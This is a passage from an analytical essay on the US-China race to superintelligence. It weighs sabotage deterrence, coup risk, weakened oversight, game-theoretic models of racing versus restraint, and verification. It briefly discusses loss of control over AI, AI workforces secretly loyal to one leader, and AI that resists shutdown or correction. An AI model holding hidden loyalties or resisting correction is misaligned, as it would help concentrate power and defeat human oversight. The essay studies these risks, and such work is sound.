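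The sabotage would escalate in stages. Spies would first find out what the rival was doing. Hackers or insiders might then secretly spoil a training run, so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They want states to spell out these stages in advance and build large data centres away from cities.

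They oppose an American Manhattan Project for the same reason. It would be hard to hide, and it relies on rivals accepting permanent inferiority, or the risk of an uncontrolled AI, rather than acting to prevent either. They agree with Katzke and Futerman that a bid for dominance would provoke an attack, but they hope the threat of one will keep the peace.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can usually see who fired and be confident of hitting back. But AI improves in small steps, with no obvious moment to attack. A rival might hide its project or disguise the source of a cyberattack, and it could rebuild a destroyed data centre. The threat of sabotage may also be hard to believe. In 2018 the American government said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging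 cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the proposal suggested a clearer threshold: states could act when a rival set thousands of AI systems to do AI research without people. This research would probably last for months, long enough for rivals to detect and disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* adds that such research could turn a lead of a few months into dominance, which would justify setting the threshold there. It is a better threshold than "too powerful", but a laboratory could cross it gradually as its staff checked less and less of the work. The same defender counts stealing a model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. If so, a state might steal a model instead of attacking.

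Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that sabotage can ruin a training run but doesn't stop algorithms and chips from improving. If better algorithms halved every year the computing power needed for a dangerous system, after three years a project could use an eighth of the original amount and would be much easier to hide. And if projects became hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could only threaten missile strikes, which would make any crisis much more dangerous.

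Mazarr thinks that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War stability, which came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, both sides would constantly prepare to attack first, on uncertain intelligence. He proposes instead that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting and dispersing their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States invest in surviving the transition to AGI rather than in winning a race or slowing it down.

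Resilience of this kind makes an attack less attractive, but it also makes racing safer for a country that still wants to dominate. If superintelligence would be decisive, a rival that could not stop the project with a limited attack would have to choose between submission and a larger war. Resilience works best if, as Fearon and Mazarr expect, no single advance leaves a nuclear power helpless.

### From power abroad to power at home

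If nobody attacked and the United States built a superintelligence it could control, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China. This would be true whether they worked for a company, a national project or a security agency. Katzke and Futerman warn that these people could stage a coup, and that the survival of democracy would depend on their good will and competence.

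The owners of a superintelligence would probably have hacking tools, surveillance and swarms of drones, all of which would work at home as well as abroad. Some military advantages bring power only over foreign countries. American presidents have long controlled nuclear missiles that could destroy any enemy, but they cannot use them to win a vote in the Senate or close a newspaper. A perfect missile shield alone would be equally useless in a coup.

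A superintelligence could also replace the people whose cooperation a coup now requires. If a plot needs 1,000 officers and officials, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, it has almost no chance of staying secret. With 20 people, the chance is about 82 per cent. In a study cited by Fearon, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that leaders could create an AI workforce loyal to one person, perhaps in ways that are hard to detect, and that this workforce might control robots and drones. Later resistance would also be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

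Fearon, a leading sceptic about the decisive advantage, does not expect AGI to provide such power. But he writes that if it did, racing for it would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it. He therefore agrees with Katzke and Futerman about what would follow from a decisive advantage.

Katzke and Futerman also draw on a 2024 essay by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh about superintelligence and constitutional limits on power. Liberal democracy grew out of a republican tradition, which opposed arbitrary rule and protected the public by limiting power. In the American system, Congress controls the money, the courts can declare an order illegal, and soldiers can refuse to carry it out. Each check works because the president needs something that other people can withhold, but whoever controlled a superintelligence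 might need nothing from them. The best remaining hope could then be an enlightened despot, which is what the American founders were trying to avoid.

### What speed and secrecy do to oversight

A race would give courts, legislatures and the public less chance to impose limits before the system was ready. Courts can rule quickly, but only if someone knows about an order and challenges it. In April 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. The seizure was public, so the mill owners could sue, and the Supreme Court ruled it illegal less than two months later. People who would challenge an order in a secret project might never learn of it, and a final ruling would come too late if the project finished its work first.

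Secrecy can shut out legislators too. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in military spending, asked about some of the Manhattan Project's sites. The secretary of war asked him to leave the matter alone, and he did. He received his first full briefing on the bomb almost two weeks after he became president. Only a few congressional leaders knew what Congress was funding. A modern project could brief a small committee, but any members who were alarmed could not tell their colleagues or voters why.

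Public debate needs time and information. An intelligence explosion that lasted less than a year could begin and end between two elections. Officials might also remove the remaining safeguards. In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, participants who expected a first-mover advantage favoured responses that would have bypassed normal government processes. Some secrecy would serve a real purpose, since a public account of the project's methods could help Chinese spies. But the same secrecy would protect insiders who wanted to misuse the project.

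### Whether American institutions would hold

Supporters of a national project have some faith in the Constitution. Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, points out that the founders divided power among three branches. Their confidence has some historical support. The United States acquired a huge permanent army and thousands of nuclear weapons without becoming a dictatorship. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, Congress transferred control of atomic weapons from the army to a civilian commission.

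Even so, nuclear weapons weakened one of the checks. A president can order a nuclear attack without asking Congress, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The other checks survived partly because nobody could govern a country with nuclear weapons alone and the armed forces still needed millions of people. This record is good evidence that American democracy could survive a new weapon, or even an AI that greatly strengthened the army, but much weaker evidence that it could survive a system able to replace soldiers, officials and police.

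Designers could try to build the missing checks into the AI. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence should follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. A system that refused to help anyone arrest judges or rig an election might be a better safeguard than a human army, because nobody could bribe or frighten it.

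A system that may disobey its operators is harder to control. Developers could reduce this problem by letting it refuse orders but never resist being switched off or corrected. However, anyone who could retrain the system on their own could remove its ability to refuse, so retraining would need the consent of several independent people, perhaps including some chosen by Congress and the courts. Outside experts would also have to check the system for hidden loyalties. These measures could stop a small group of insiders, but they would be less effective against a president whose party controlled Congress and was willing to rewrite the rules.

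All of this would have to be in place before the system became powerful, since afterwards its controllers could refuse limits. Designing it would take political philosophers and lawyers as well as engineers, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that a racing project would leave enough time for that work. A careful project might manage it, so this reply supports slower development under public rules, even if a single government project does the developing.

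Supporters of racing can still reply that a Chinese victory might be worse. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia. A modest risk to American democracy might therefore be worth taking if rule by a foreign dictatorship were otherwise certain.

How modest the risk would have to be depends on how racing affects it. Suppose that one of the two countries will certainly build superintelligence, and that if the United States proceeds carefully, it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 75 per cent chance of remaining a democracy. The chance of both is 37.5 per cent. If racing raised the chance of finishing first to 70 per cent and left the domestic risk unchanged, the chance of both would rise to 52.5 per cent, and racing would be the better choice. But if the speed and secrecy of the race also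 cut the chance of remaining a democracy to 50 per cent, the chance of both would be 35 per cent, slightly lower than if the country had proceeded carefully.

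## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

Those figures assume that one of the two countries will certainly build superintelligence. Both could hold back instead. Whether that would last depends on what each would do if it believed the other had stopped.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a *trust dilemma*, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Game theorists also call the trust dilemma a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone.

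### The payoffs in each game

Supporters of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not they use the name. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent their view with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

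Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, with payoffs like these:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

A country that races alone gets only 2 because it still risks a war, an AI it can't control and the end of its own democracy. The United States therefore does better by holding back if China does, but if China races, it gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, so either could last.

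(The table printed in *The Manhattan Trap* matches its text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. Anyone who follows the usual convention and reads the row player's payoff first will find that holding back is always best, even against a racer, which is a different game.)

Suppose inspectors prove to the United States that China has stopped racing. In a trust dilemma, the United States would then want to stop too, so an agreement needs only enough confidence on both sides, which verification might provide. In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would still want to race, because its best outcome is to race while China holds back. An agreement would therefore need rewards or penalties large enough to change the payoffs, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could do this when survival is at stake.

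The two games also differ in whether racing is self-defeating. In a prisoner's dilemma, countries that race both do worse than if both had held back, but each still does better than if it alone had held back. In a trust dilemma, a country that races against a rival who would have held back harms itself, getting a payoff of 2 instead of 10.

### How much confidence restraint needs

No government can be sure what its rival is doing. Let *p* be the chance, in Washington's judgement, that China is holding back. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if

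10*p* > 1 + *p*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/9.

On these figures, Washington should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that China isn't cheating, even if it thinks China probably is. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, racing would be worth 1 + 8*p*, and the United States would need to be more than 50 per cent confident. With a payoff of 9.9, it would need to be about 91 per cent confident. Above 10, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

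The required confidence that a rival will show restraint depends on how much a country loses by racing when its rival is restrained (8 points in Katzke and Futerman's table) compared with how much it loses by holding back when its rival races (1 point). In their table, the required confidence is 1/(1 + 8), or 1/9. Katzke and Futerman say that it falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, which isn't quite right. Raising a lone racer's payoff from 2 to 9 would raise the required confidence but leave that gap at 9 points.

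That 1 point is also open to dispute, since it means domination by China would be barely worse than a race. A government that dreaded domination might score it at −9. Holding back against a racer would then be 10 points worse than racing, and the required confidence would rise to 10/18, or about 56 per cent.

In the paper's own example, building a superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and the United States should hold back only if it is more than 90 per cent confident that China will too. This is still a trust dilemma, because the United States would stop if it were certain that China had. The required confidence is much higher than the 11 per cent implied by the paper's table because a country that races in the example will probably come through unharmed, while in the table it loses almost everything.

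### How dangerous racing has to be

A race can be extremely dangerous and still be a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this, perhaps unintentionally, by revising their payoffs in stages. After setting out the risks of a race, they cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries still race and get the lower payoff.

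Next, they lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A country whose rival holds back now gets the same payoff whether it races or not. They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than holding back and sometimes better. They get a trust dilemma only when they also raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the risks of AI and perhaps of war. Each country then does better to hold back if it is more than one-third confident that the other will too.

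Their trust dilemma therefore depends on the benefits they hope cooperation would bring, but they could have reached it more directly. They count the added dangers of racing only when both countries race, though a lone racer would also have less time for safety work and might provoke an attack. Cutting the lone racer's payoff to 2 for this reason, while keeping mutual restraint at 3, would have produced a trust dilemma with a required confidence of one-half. They warn readers to rely on the order of their payoffs rather than the exact numbers, so these thresholds are only illustrative.

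*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be for the race to be a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it and keeps control, it gains as much as its rival loses. If it loses control, both suffer a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side that races alone breaks even at a 10 per cent chance of losing control, since a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1 balances a 10 per cent chance of losing 9. Above 10 per cent, the race is a trust dilemma. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

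The essay replies to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners. Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI and using it are the same act. In Ash's view, a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheated, and restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, a crossover of 50 per cent means that a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, which few people would accept if the catastrophe was human extinction.

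The essay also points out, correctly, that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. But the fear of losing still affects how much confidence a country needs. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and the risk is 11 per cent, just above the crossover, each side must be about 90 per cent sure that the other will hold back, so an agreement would be very fragile. At a 20 per cent risk, the figure falls to 44 per cent, but it rises to 71 per cent if losing to a rival is five times as bad as winning is good. Ash's worry is therefore a good reason to demand strict verification, though it doesn't make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

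### RAND's model of acceleration

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, take a more neutral approach. In their model for RAND, two countries choose between a normal pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them will certainly reach AGI first. The choice depends on four quantities:

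- *A* is the payoff for being first.
- *B* is the payoff for being second, since the loser can still adopt the technology.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the normal pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is always below one-half.
- *c* is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates, for example through an uncontrolled AI, a new weapon or a war.

When both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, the race is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here has the same structure as a trust dilemma.

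For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| Outcome for one country | Formula | If *c* = 1 | If *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 5 | 4 |
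| Only its rival accelerates | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 3.4 | 2.4 |

When *c* is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 6.6 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3.4 if the rival accelerates. When *c* is 2, accelerating alone brings only 5.6, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will keep the normal pace.

But holding back would require a lot of trust. In this model, each side would need to be 80 per cent confident that the other will also hold back, which is the gain from accelerating divided by the shared cost (1.6/2). Lowering that to Katzke and Futerman's one in nine would require a shared cost of 14.4, more than the value of coming first. That figure will seem reasonable to people who expect a race to end in extinction, but not to people who expect damaging but limited accidents. If the second group is right, even a trust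 dilemma would be hard to escape.

### When the choice comes round again

Governments can change their AI policies every year, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose repeatedly until one reaches AGI, with each earning ordinary returns from its progress in the meantime. Restraint can then last even where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cheats may face the consequences for years. Under one such arrangement, called a *grim trigger*, both countries keep the normal pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently.

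Suppose *c* is 1, and a country gets 1 each period if both show restraint, 0.8 if both accelerate and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any period, keeping the agreement is worth 15 and cheating about 13. If the chance is 90 per cent, keeping the agreement is worth about 6.1 and cheating 6.6, because AGI will probably arrive before the punishment for cheating has much effect.

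An agreement could therefore hold for years and then collapse when both governments came to think AGI was close. In the example, mutual restraint also leaves both countries better off in the meantime than mutual acceleration, perhaps because neither has to overspend on data centres. If racing made both countries richer along the way, the punishment would be weaker. The punishment would not work at all if a country could cheat undetected.

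### When a second racer adds risk

In the RAND model, the full cost *c* applies as soon as either country accelerates. If one country accelerates, the other can do the same without adding to that cost, and doing so always improves its chance of coming first. The model therefore builds in one of the main claims made for racing, that a country has to race if its rival does. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

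A second project would probably increase the risk, because it is another source of dangerous systems and leaves the first racer less time for safety work. The added risk would be small if both projects had the same flaws, or if the first racer was certain to finish long before the second had built anything dangerous.

The table below uses the same numbers as before but adds an extra cost when the second country joins.

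| Cost when one country accelerates | Extra cost when both do | Best reply to a restrained rival | Best reply to a racing rival | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Race (6.6 against 6) | Race (5 against 3.4) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 0 | Hold back (6 against 5.6) | Race (4 against 2.4) | Trust dilemma |
| 1 | 2 | Race (6.6 against 6) | Hold back (3.4 against 3) | Chicken |
| 2 | 2 | Hold back (6 against 5.6) | Hold back (2.4 against 2) | Harmony |

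In a *harmony* game, restraint is best whatever the rival does, even if it is certain to race, so racing would be self-defeating in the strictest sense. In a reply to a reader, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly accepts that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, pausing would always be the better choice above some level of risk.

In *chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, each country wants to race alone. The race to AGI takes this form if a second racer adds enough risk. Abraham and colleagues call chicken unrealistic for AGI because in their model it would require something strange, such as the slower country being more likely to win, but enough added risk makes such a condition unnecessary. Each government would want to commit early and publicly to racing so that its rival gave way, and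 if both tried this, they would bring about the worst outcome.

Smaller additions to the risk also matter. If one racer causes a loss of 2 and a second adds 1, the game is still a trust dilemma, but the required confidence falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

### When one country is ahead

The two countries are equals in all these tables. Roussel and colleagues give one country a lead in the model where a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the benefit of a safe win, for each state to pause.

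Suppose two equal states place no value on losing and face low technological uncertainty. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they are in a trust dilemma. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each should pause even if the other races.

Suppose the front-runner has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states follow the same policy. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the front-runner does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does. But the laggard does better by racing, because racing against a paused front-runner roughly triples its chance of winning, from 12 per cent to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this *subversion*. The laggard would join the pause only if it thought a catastrophe was at least about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win was good.

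This complicates Katzke and Futerman's case, in which both countries have the same reason to stop. An American lead might make restraint attractive to the United States but leave China with the stronger temptation to cheat. To hold back as well, China would then need to fear a catastrophe more than the United States does, or to receive a share of the benefits that made losing the race less harmful.

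### Sabotage as another choice

A state can also attack its rival's project, whether or not it is racing itself. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds this option in another set of models for RAND. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so in equilibrium both do.

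Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. In the grim trigger example, repeated play made it more stable. Repeated dealings between governments are therefore not by themselves a reason for optimism, since governments may use them to punish cheating or to do each other more damage.

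Root's equilibrium differs from the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because both states carry out the sabotage instead of only threatening it. If Mazarr is right that neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons, sabotage would be less tempting than in Root's model, although covert interference with a few training runs might still seem worth trying.

In Root's models, cooperation becomes possible only when he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI to other actors. Using different assumptions, Abraham and colleagues similarly find that restraint is stable in a single round of their game only if the shared harm is large enough. Neither RAND study measures that harm, so neither can establish whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

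### Whose payoffs count

States don't have payoffs in the way that people do. A handful of leaders decide whether to race, and they may value victory more, or fear catastrophe less, than the citizens who would live with the result.

A small difference between how leaders and citizens weigh the stakes could put leaders in a prisoner's dilemma while citizens are in a trust dilemma. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 2, citizens who value coming first at 10 are in a trust dilemma. Suppose a president values it at 13 because it would also bring re-election and a place in history. The president's gain from accelerating alone is then 2.2, rather than 1.6. This exceeds the shared cost, so the president is in a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who valued coming first at 10 but ignored a quarter of the danger would be in one too.

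Roussel and colleagues argue that an American government competes with the other party every four years as well as with China, and that what helps it in one contest may hurt the country in the other. A president who stopped a popular national project to prevent a disaster might lose an election before anyone knew whether the danger had been real.

Leaders who would control a superintelligence could also gain from the end of democracy at home and might welcome it, though their citizens would count it as a loss. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested a more personal motive, which is that an ageing leader might hope superintelligence would arrive in time to extend his life.

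Katzke and Futerman anticipate part of this objection. They mention Arthur Compton's view that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, but say their argument doesn't require leaders to be that selfless. Even a purely self-interested state wants to avoid a war or an uncontrolled AI. This is a good reply for those two dangers, since leaders would probably die along with everyone else. Authoritarian leaders may have even more reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, because their rule depends on control. But the reply doesn't apply to the danger to democracy, so an estimate of how much a race would harm a self-interested leader should leave that danger out.

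### When governments see the danger differently

The models above also assume that both governments agree about the danger. Suppose instead that Washington thinks the shared cost is 2 and Beijing thinks it is 1. Washington would hold back if it trusted Beijing to do the same, but Beijing believes it does better by accelerating whatever Washington does. If Washington understood this, it would accelerate too. One government's belief that it is in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore enough to start a race.

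Even shared beliefs may not help if neither government knows that the other holds them. If both think the cost is 2, each will hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that the other will too. An American president who thinks there is only a 70 per cent chance that Beijing takes the danger seriously will race, even if Beijing privately shares the president's view of the risks. Abraham and colleagues therefore want ways for the two governments to share information and establish common knowledge of the risks.

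Speeches are a poor way to convince a rival government that AI is dangerous. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but a country that is behind would benefit from frightening its rival into slowing down, even if it didn't believe the warning itself. Officials in Beijing could be just as suspicious of American warnings that came with new restrictions on Chinese technology. Evidence that each government can check for itself, such as a dangerous failure that its own scientists can reproduce, would be more convincing.

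Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly recognise the danger. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others set up afterwards. But most of the official actions they list date from 2023 and 2024, before President Trump returned to office with a policy of winning the race. Signing a declaration is also much easier for a government than stopping a project. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. The lack of an agreement doesn't show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because two countries that don't trust each other will also race in a trust dilemma.

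A government's actions can change its rival's beliefs more than its statements can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that a full race had not yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open. They warned that by racing, a country might convince its rival that racing was necessary. This would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, because the rival would be racing anyway, but it could decide the outcome in a trust dilemma. With their final payoffs, the Chinese government would hold back if it saw a 50 per cent chance of American restraint, but would race if an American crash programme reduced that estimate to 20 per cent. American officials could then cite the Chinese programme to justify having started their own.

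## What to do if the rival may not stop

A government can accept that a race would be terrible and still think losing to China would be worse. Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but their own example best supports this view. If building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China builds it instead, a state that puts survival first will build it.

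The example is a reply to Nathan Sears, a political scientist who saw a puzzle in the theory that states put survival first. No state can survive human extinction, so the theory implies that states should work hard to remove threats to humanity, but they often don't. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state may tolerate such a threat because removing it would expose the state to a more likely danger from a rival.

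### When building stops being safer

Adding the risks of war and the loss of democracy at home can reverse that answer. To find how large they must be, let *r* be the chance of either one in the cases where engineers keep control. The total risk of building is then 0.10 + 0.90*r*, which equals the 20 per cent risk of holding back if

0.10 + 0.90*r* = 0.20, which gives *r* = 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

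Above that figure, the United States is safer if it holds back. A 6 per cent chance of war and a separate 6 per cent chance of a coup would together exceed it.

The extra risk could also come from China. The example assumes that an American superintelligence would permanently end the Chinese threat. If there were an 11 per cent chance that China would still build its own, building first would again have no advantage.

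A supporter of racing can fairly object that only the danger racing adds should count against it, since the two countries might fight over Taiwan anyway. If there is a 4 per cent chance of such a war even when China builds nothing, the risk of holding back rises from 20 to about 23 per cent, and *r* would have to reach about 15 per cent. RAND judged war unlikely in absolute terms in its study of preventive attacks, so supporters have some room to argue that the added danger is smaller than this.

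### If extinction is worse than defeat

The example also treats extinction and defeat as equally bad. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which ranked defeat as worse. But extinction is permanent, while a defeated country may recover, as Germany and Japan did after 1945. A dictatorship with superintelligence might last much longer than a military occupation, so the difference is smaller than those cases suggest, but few people would say that defeat is as bad as extinction.

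Suppose that extinction is *k* times as bad as defeat, that losing control means extinction, and that China is as likely to lose control as the United States. The expected harm from building is then 0.1*k*. If *p* is the chance that China builds when the United States holds back, the expected harm from holding back is *p*(0.1*k* + 0.9). The two are equal when *p* is *k*/(*k* + 9).

The table shows how likely China must be to build superintelligence for the United States to do better by building it first. The last column adds an 11 per cent risk of a war or coup that is as bad as defeat.

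| How bad extinction is compared with defeat | No risk of war or a coup | 11% risk of war or a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 10% | 20% |
| 3 times as bad | 25% | 33% |
| 9 times as bad | 50% | 56% |
| 81 times as bad | 90% | 91% |

In the original example, *p* is 20 per cent. The United States should therefore hold back if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as defeat, even with no risk of war or a coup.

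But all of these thresholds are below 100 per cent. If China is certain to build and is as likely as the United States to lose control, American restraint gives up the chance to win without making extinction less likely. The case for building is stronger if China is more careless than the United States. If China has a 30 per cent chance of losing control and the United States has a 10 per cent chance, the United States should build whenever China's chance of building is above one-third, however bad extinction would be.

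Critics can answer that a Chinese project would be less careless if the United States held back, because it would have less reason to hurry. Suppose that its chance of losing control would then be only 5 per cent, while the American project's stayed at 10 per cent. If extinction were more than 19 times as bad as defeat, the United States should hold back even if China was certain to build. Hardly any president would follow that advice, since it means accepting almost certain defeat to halve the risk of extinction.

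### Whether China is racing

The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely China is to build superintelligence, and there is little public evidence that it is trying. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated a foreign threat because they would gain from a competitive policy. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

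A company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, and some evidence does suggest a race. *The three main doctrines* also cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan of investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. None of this is strong evidence of a race. The bank's money could pay for AI in factories and hospitals, and a government might restrict travel simply to protect its companies' secrets.

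China may also be competing hard for something other than superintelligence. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that American security officials are preparing for a sprint to AGI when the real contest is a marathon to spread AI through the economy. A country could spend enormous sums on spreading AI without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

The American government doesn't always behave as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Officials who believed that the first superintelligence would decide the rivalry probably wouldn't let their rival buy the chips to build it.

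However, a secret Chinese project might leave few public signs, and China could start one later if superintelligence looked close. The evidence that China isn't racing is therefore a good reason for the United States not to start a race now, but it can't show what China would do in 2028.

### How talk of a race could start one

The United States should base its choice on how likely China is to build superintelligence *if the United States holds back*, because an American crash programme could itself make China more likely to build it. Rendall and colleagues think that even talk of a race might do this, since China may feel compelled to join if the idea takes hold. Sears offers some historical support in his study of ten issues that people had presented as threats to humanity, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and AI. In each, one side described a danger to everyone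 that called for joint restraint, while another described a contest for national survival. States had some success when the first description won, as with the ozone hole, but failed to put atomic energy under international control after 1945, when the second won.

Futerman uses this history to argue that Aschenbrenner's essays could help create the dangerous world they describe. By his count, *Situational Awareness* mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. A government that has told voters their survival depends on winning may treat a rival's offer to talk as a trick.

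But the United States and the Soviet Union already distrusted each other in 1946, so distrust may explain both the language of national survival and the failure to agree. Language aside, the ozone agreement was also easier to reach because no country gave up a military advantage by replacing the chemicals in its refrigerators. Sears's cases suggest that rivalry and talk of national survival reinforce each other, but they are weaker evidence that better language would have been enough to produce an agreement.

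The effect inside the United States is easier to see. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Altman told the same hearing that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". A Chinese official who read the transcript would have had little reason to expect restraint from either party.

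### How to check an agreement

In a trust dilemma, an agreement requires only that each side be confident enough that the other isn't cheating. Katzke and Futerman propose combining several kinds of checks, so that one might catch cheating that another missed.

Satellites could look for very large data centres, which need huge buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Neither government would have to let anyone in, and the pictures would reveal little that the other side didn't already know. But satellites can't show what the chips are doing. Inspectors or outside auditors could count the chips in a building and compare the records there with what the operator had declared. Devices built into the chips might record how much computation the chips had done or prevent them from running together in very large groups. Employees could also report a secret project, especially if the agreement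 protected them from punishment.

Several weak checks can together provide useful evidence. Suppose that Washington sees an even chance that China is cheating, and that three independent checks would each detect cheating half the time. If all three find nothing, the chance that China is cheating falls to about 11 per cent. The true figure would probably be higher, because a government that could hide a project from satellites might also know how to hide it from inspectors.

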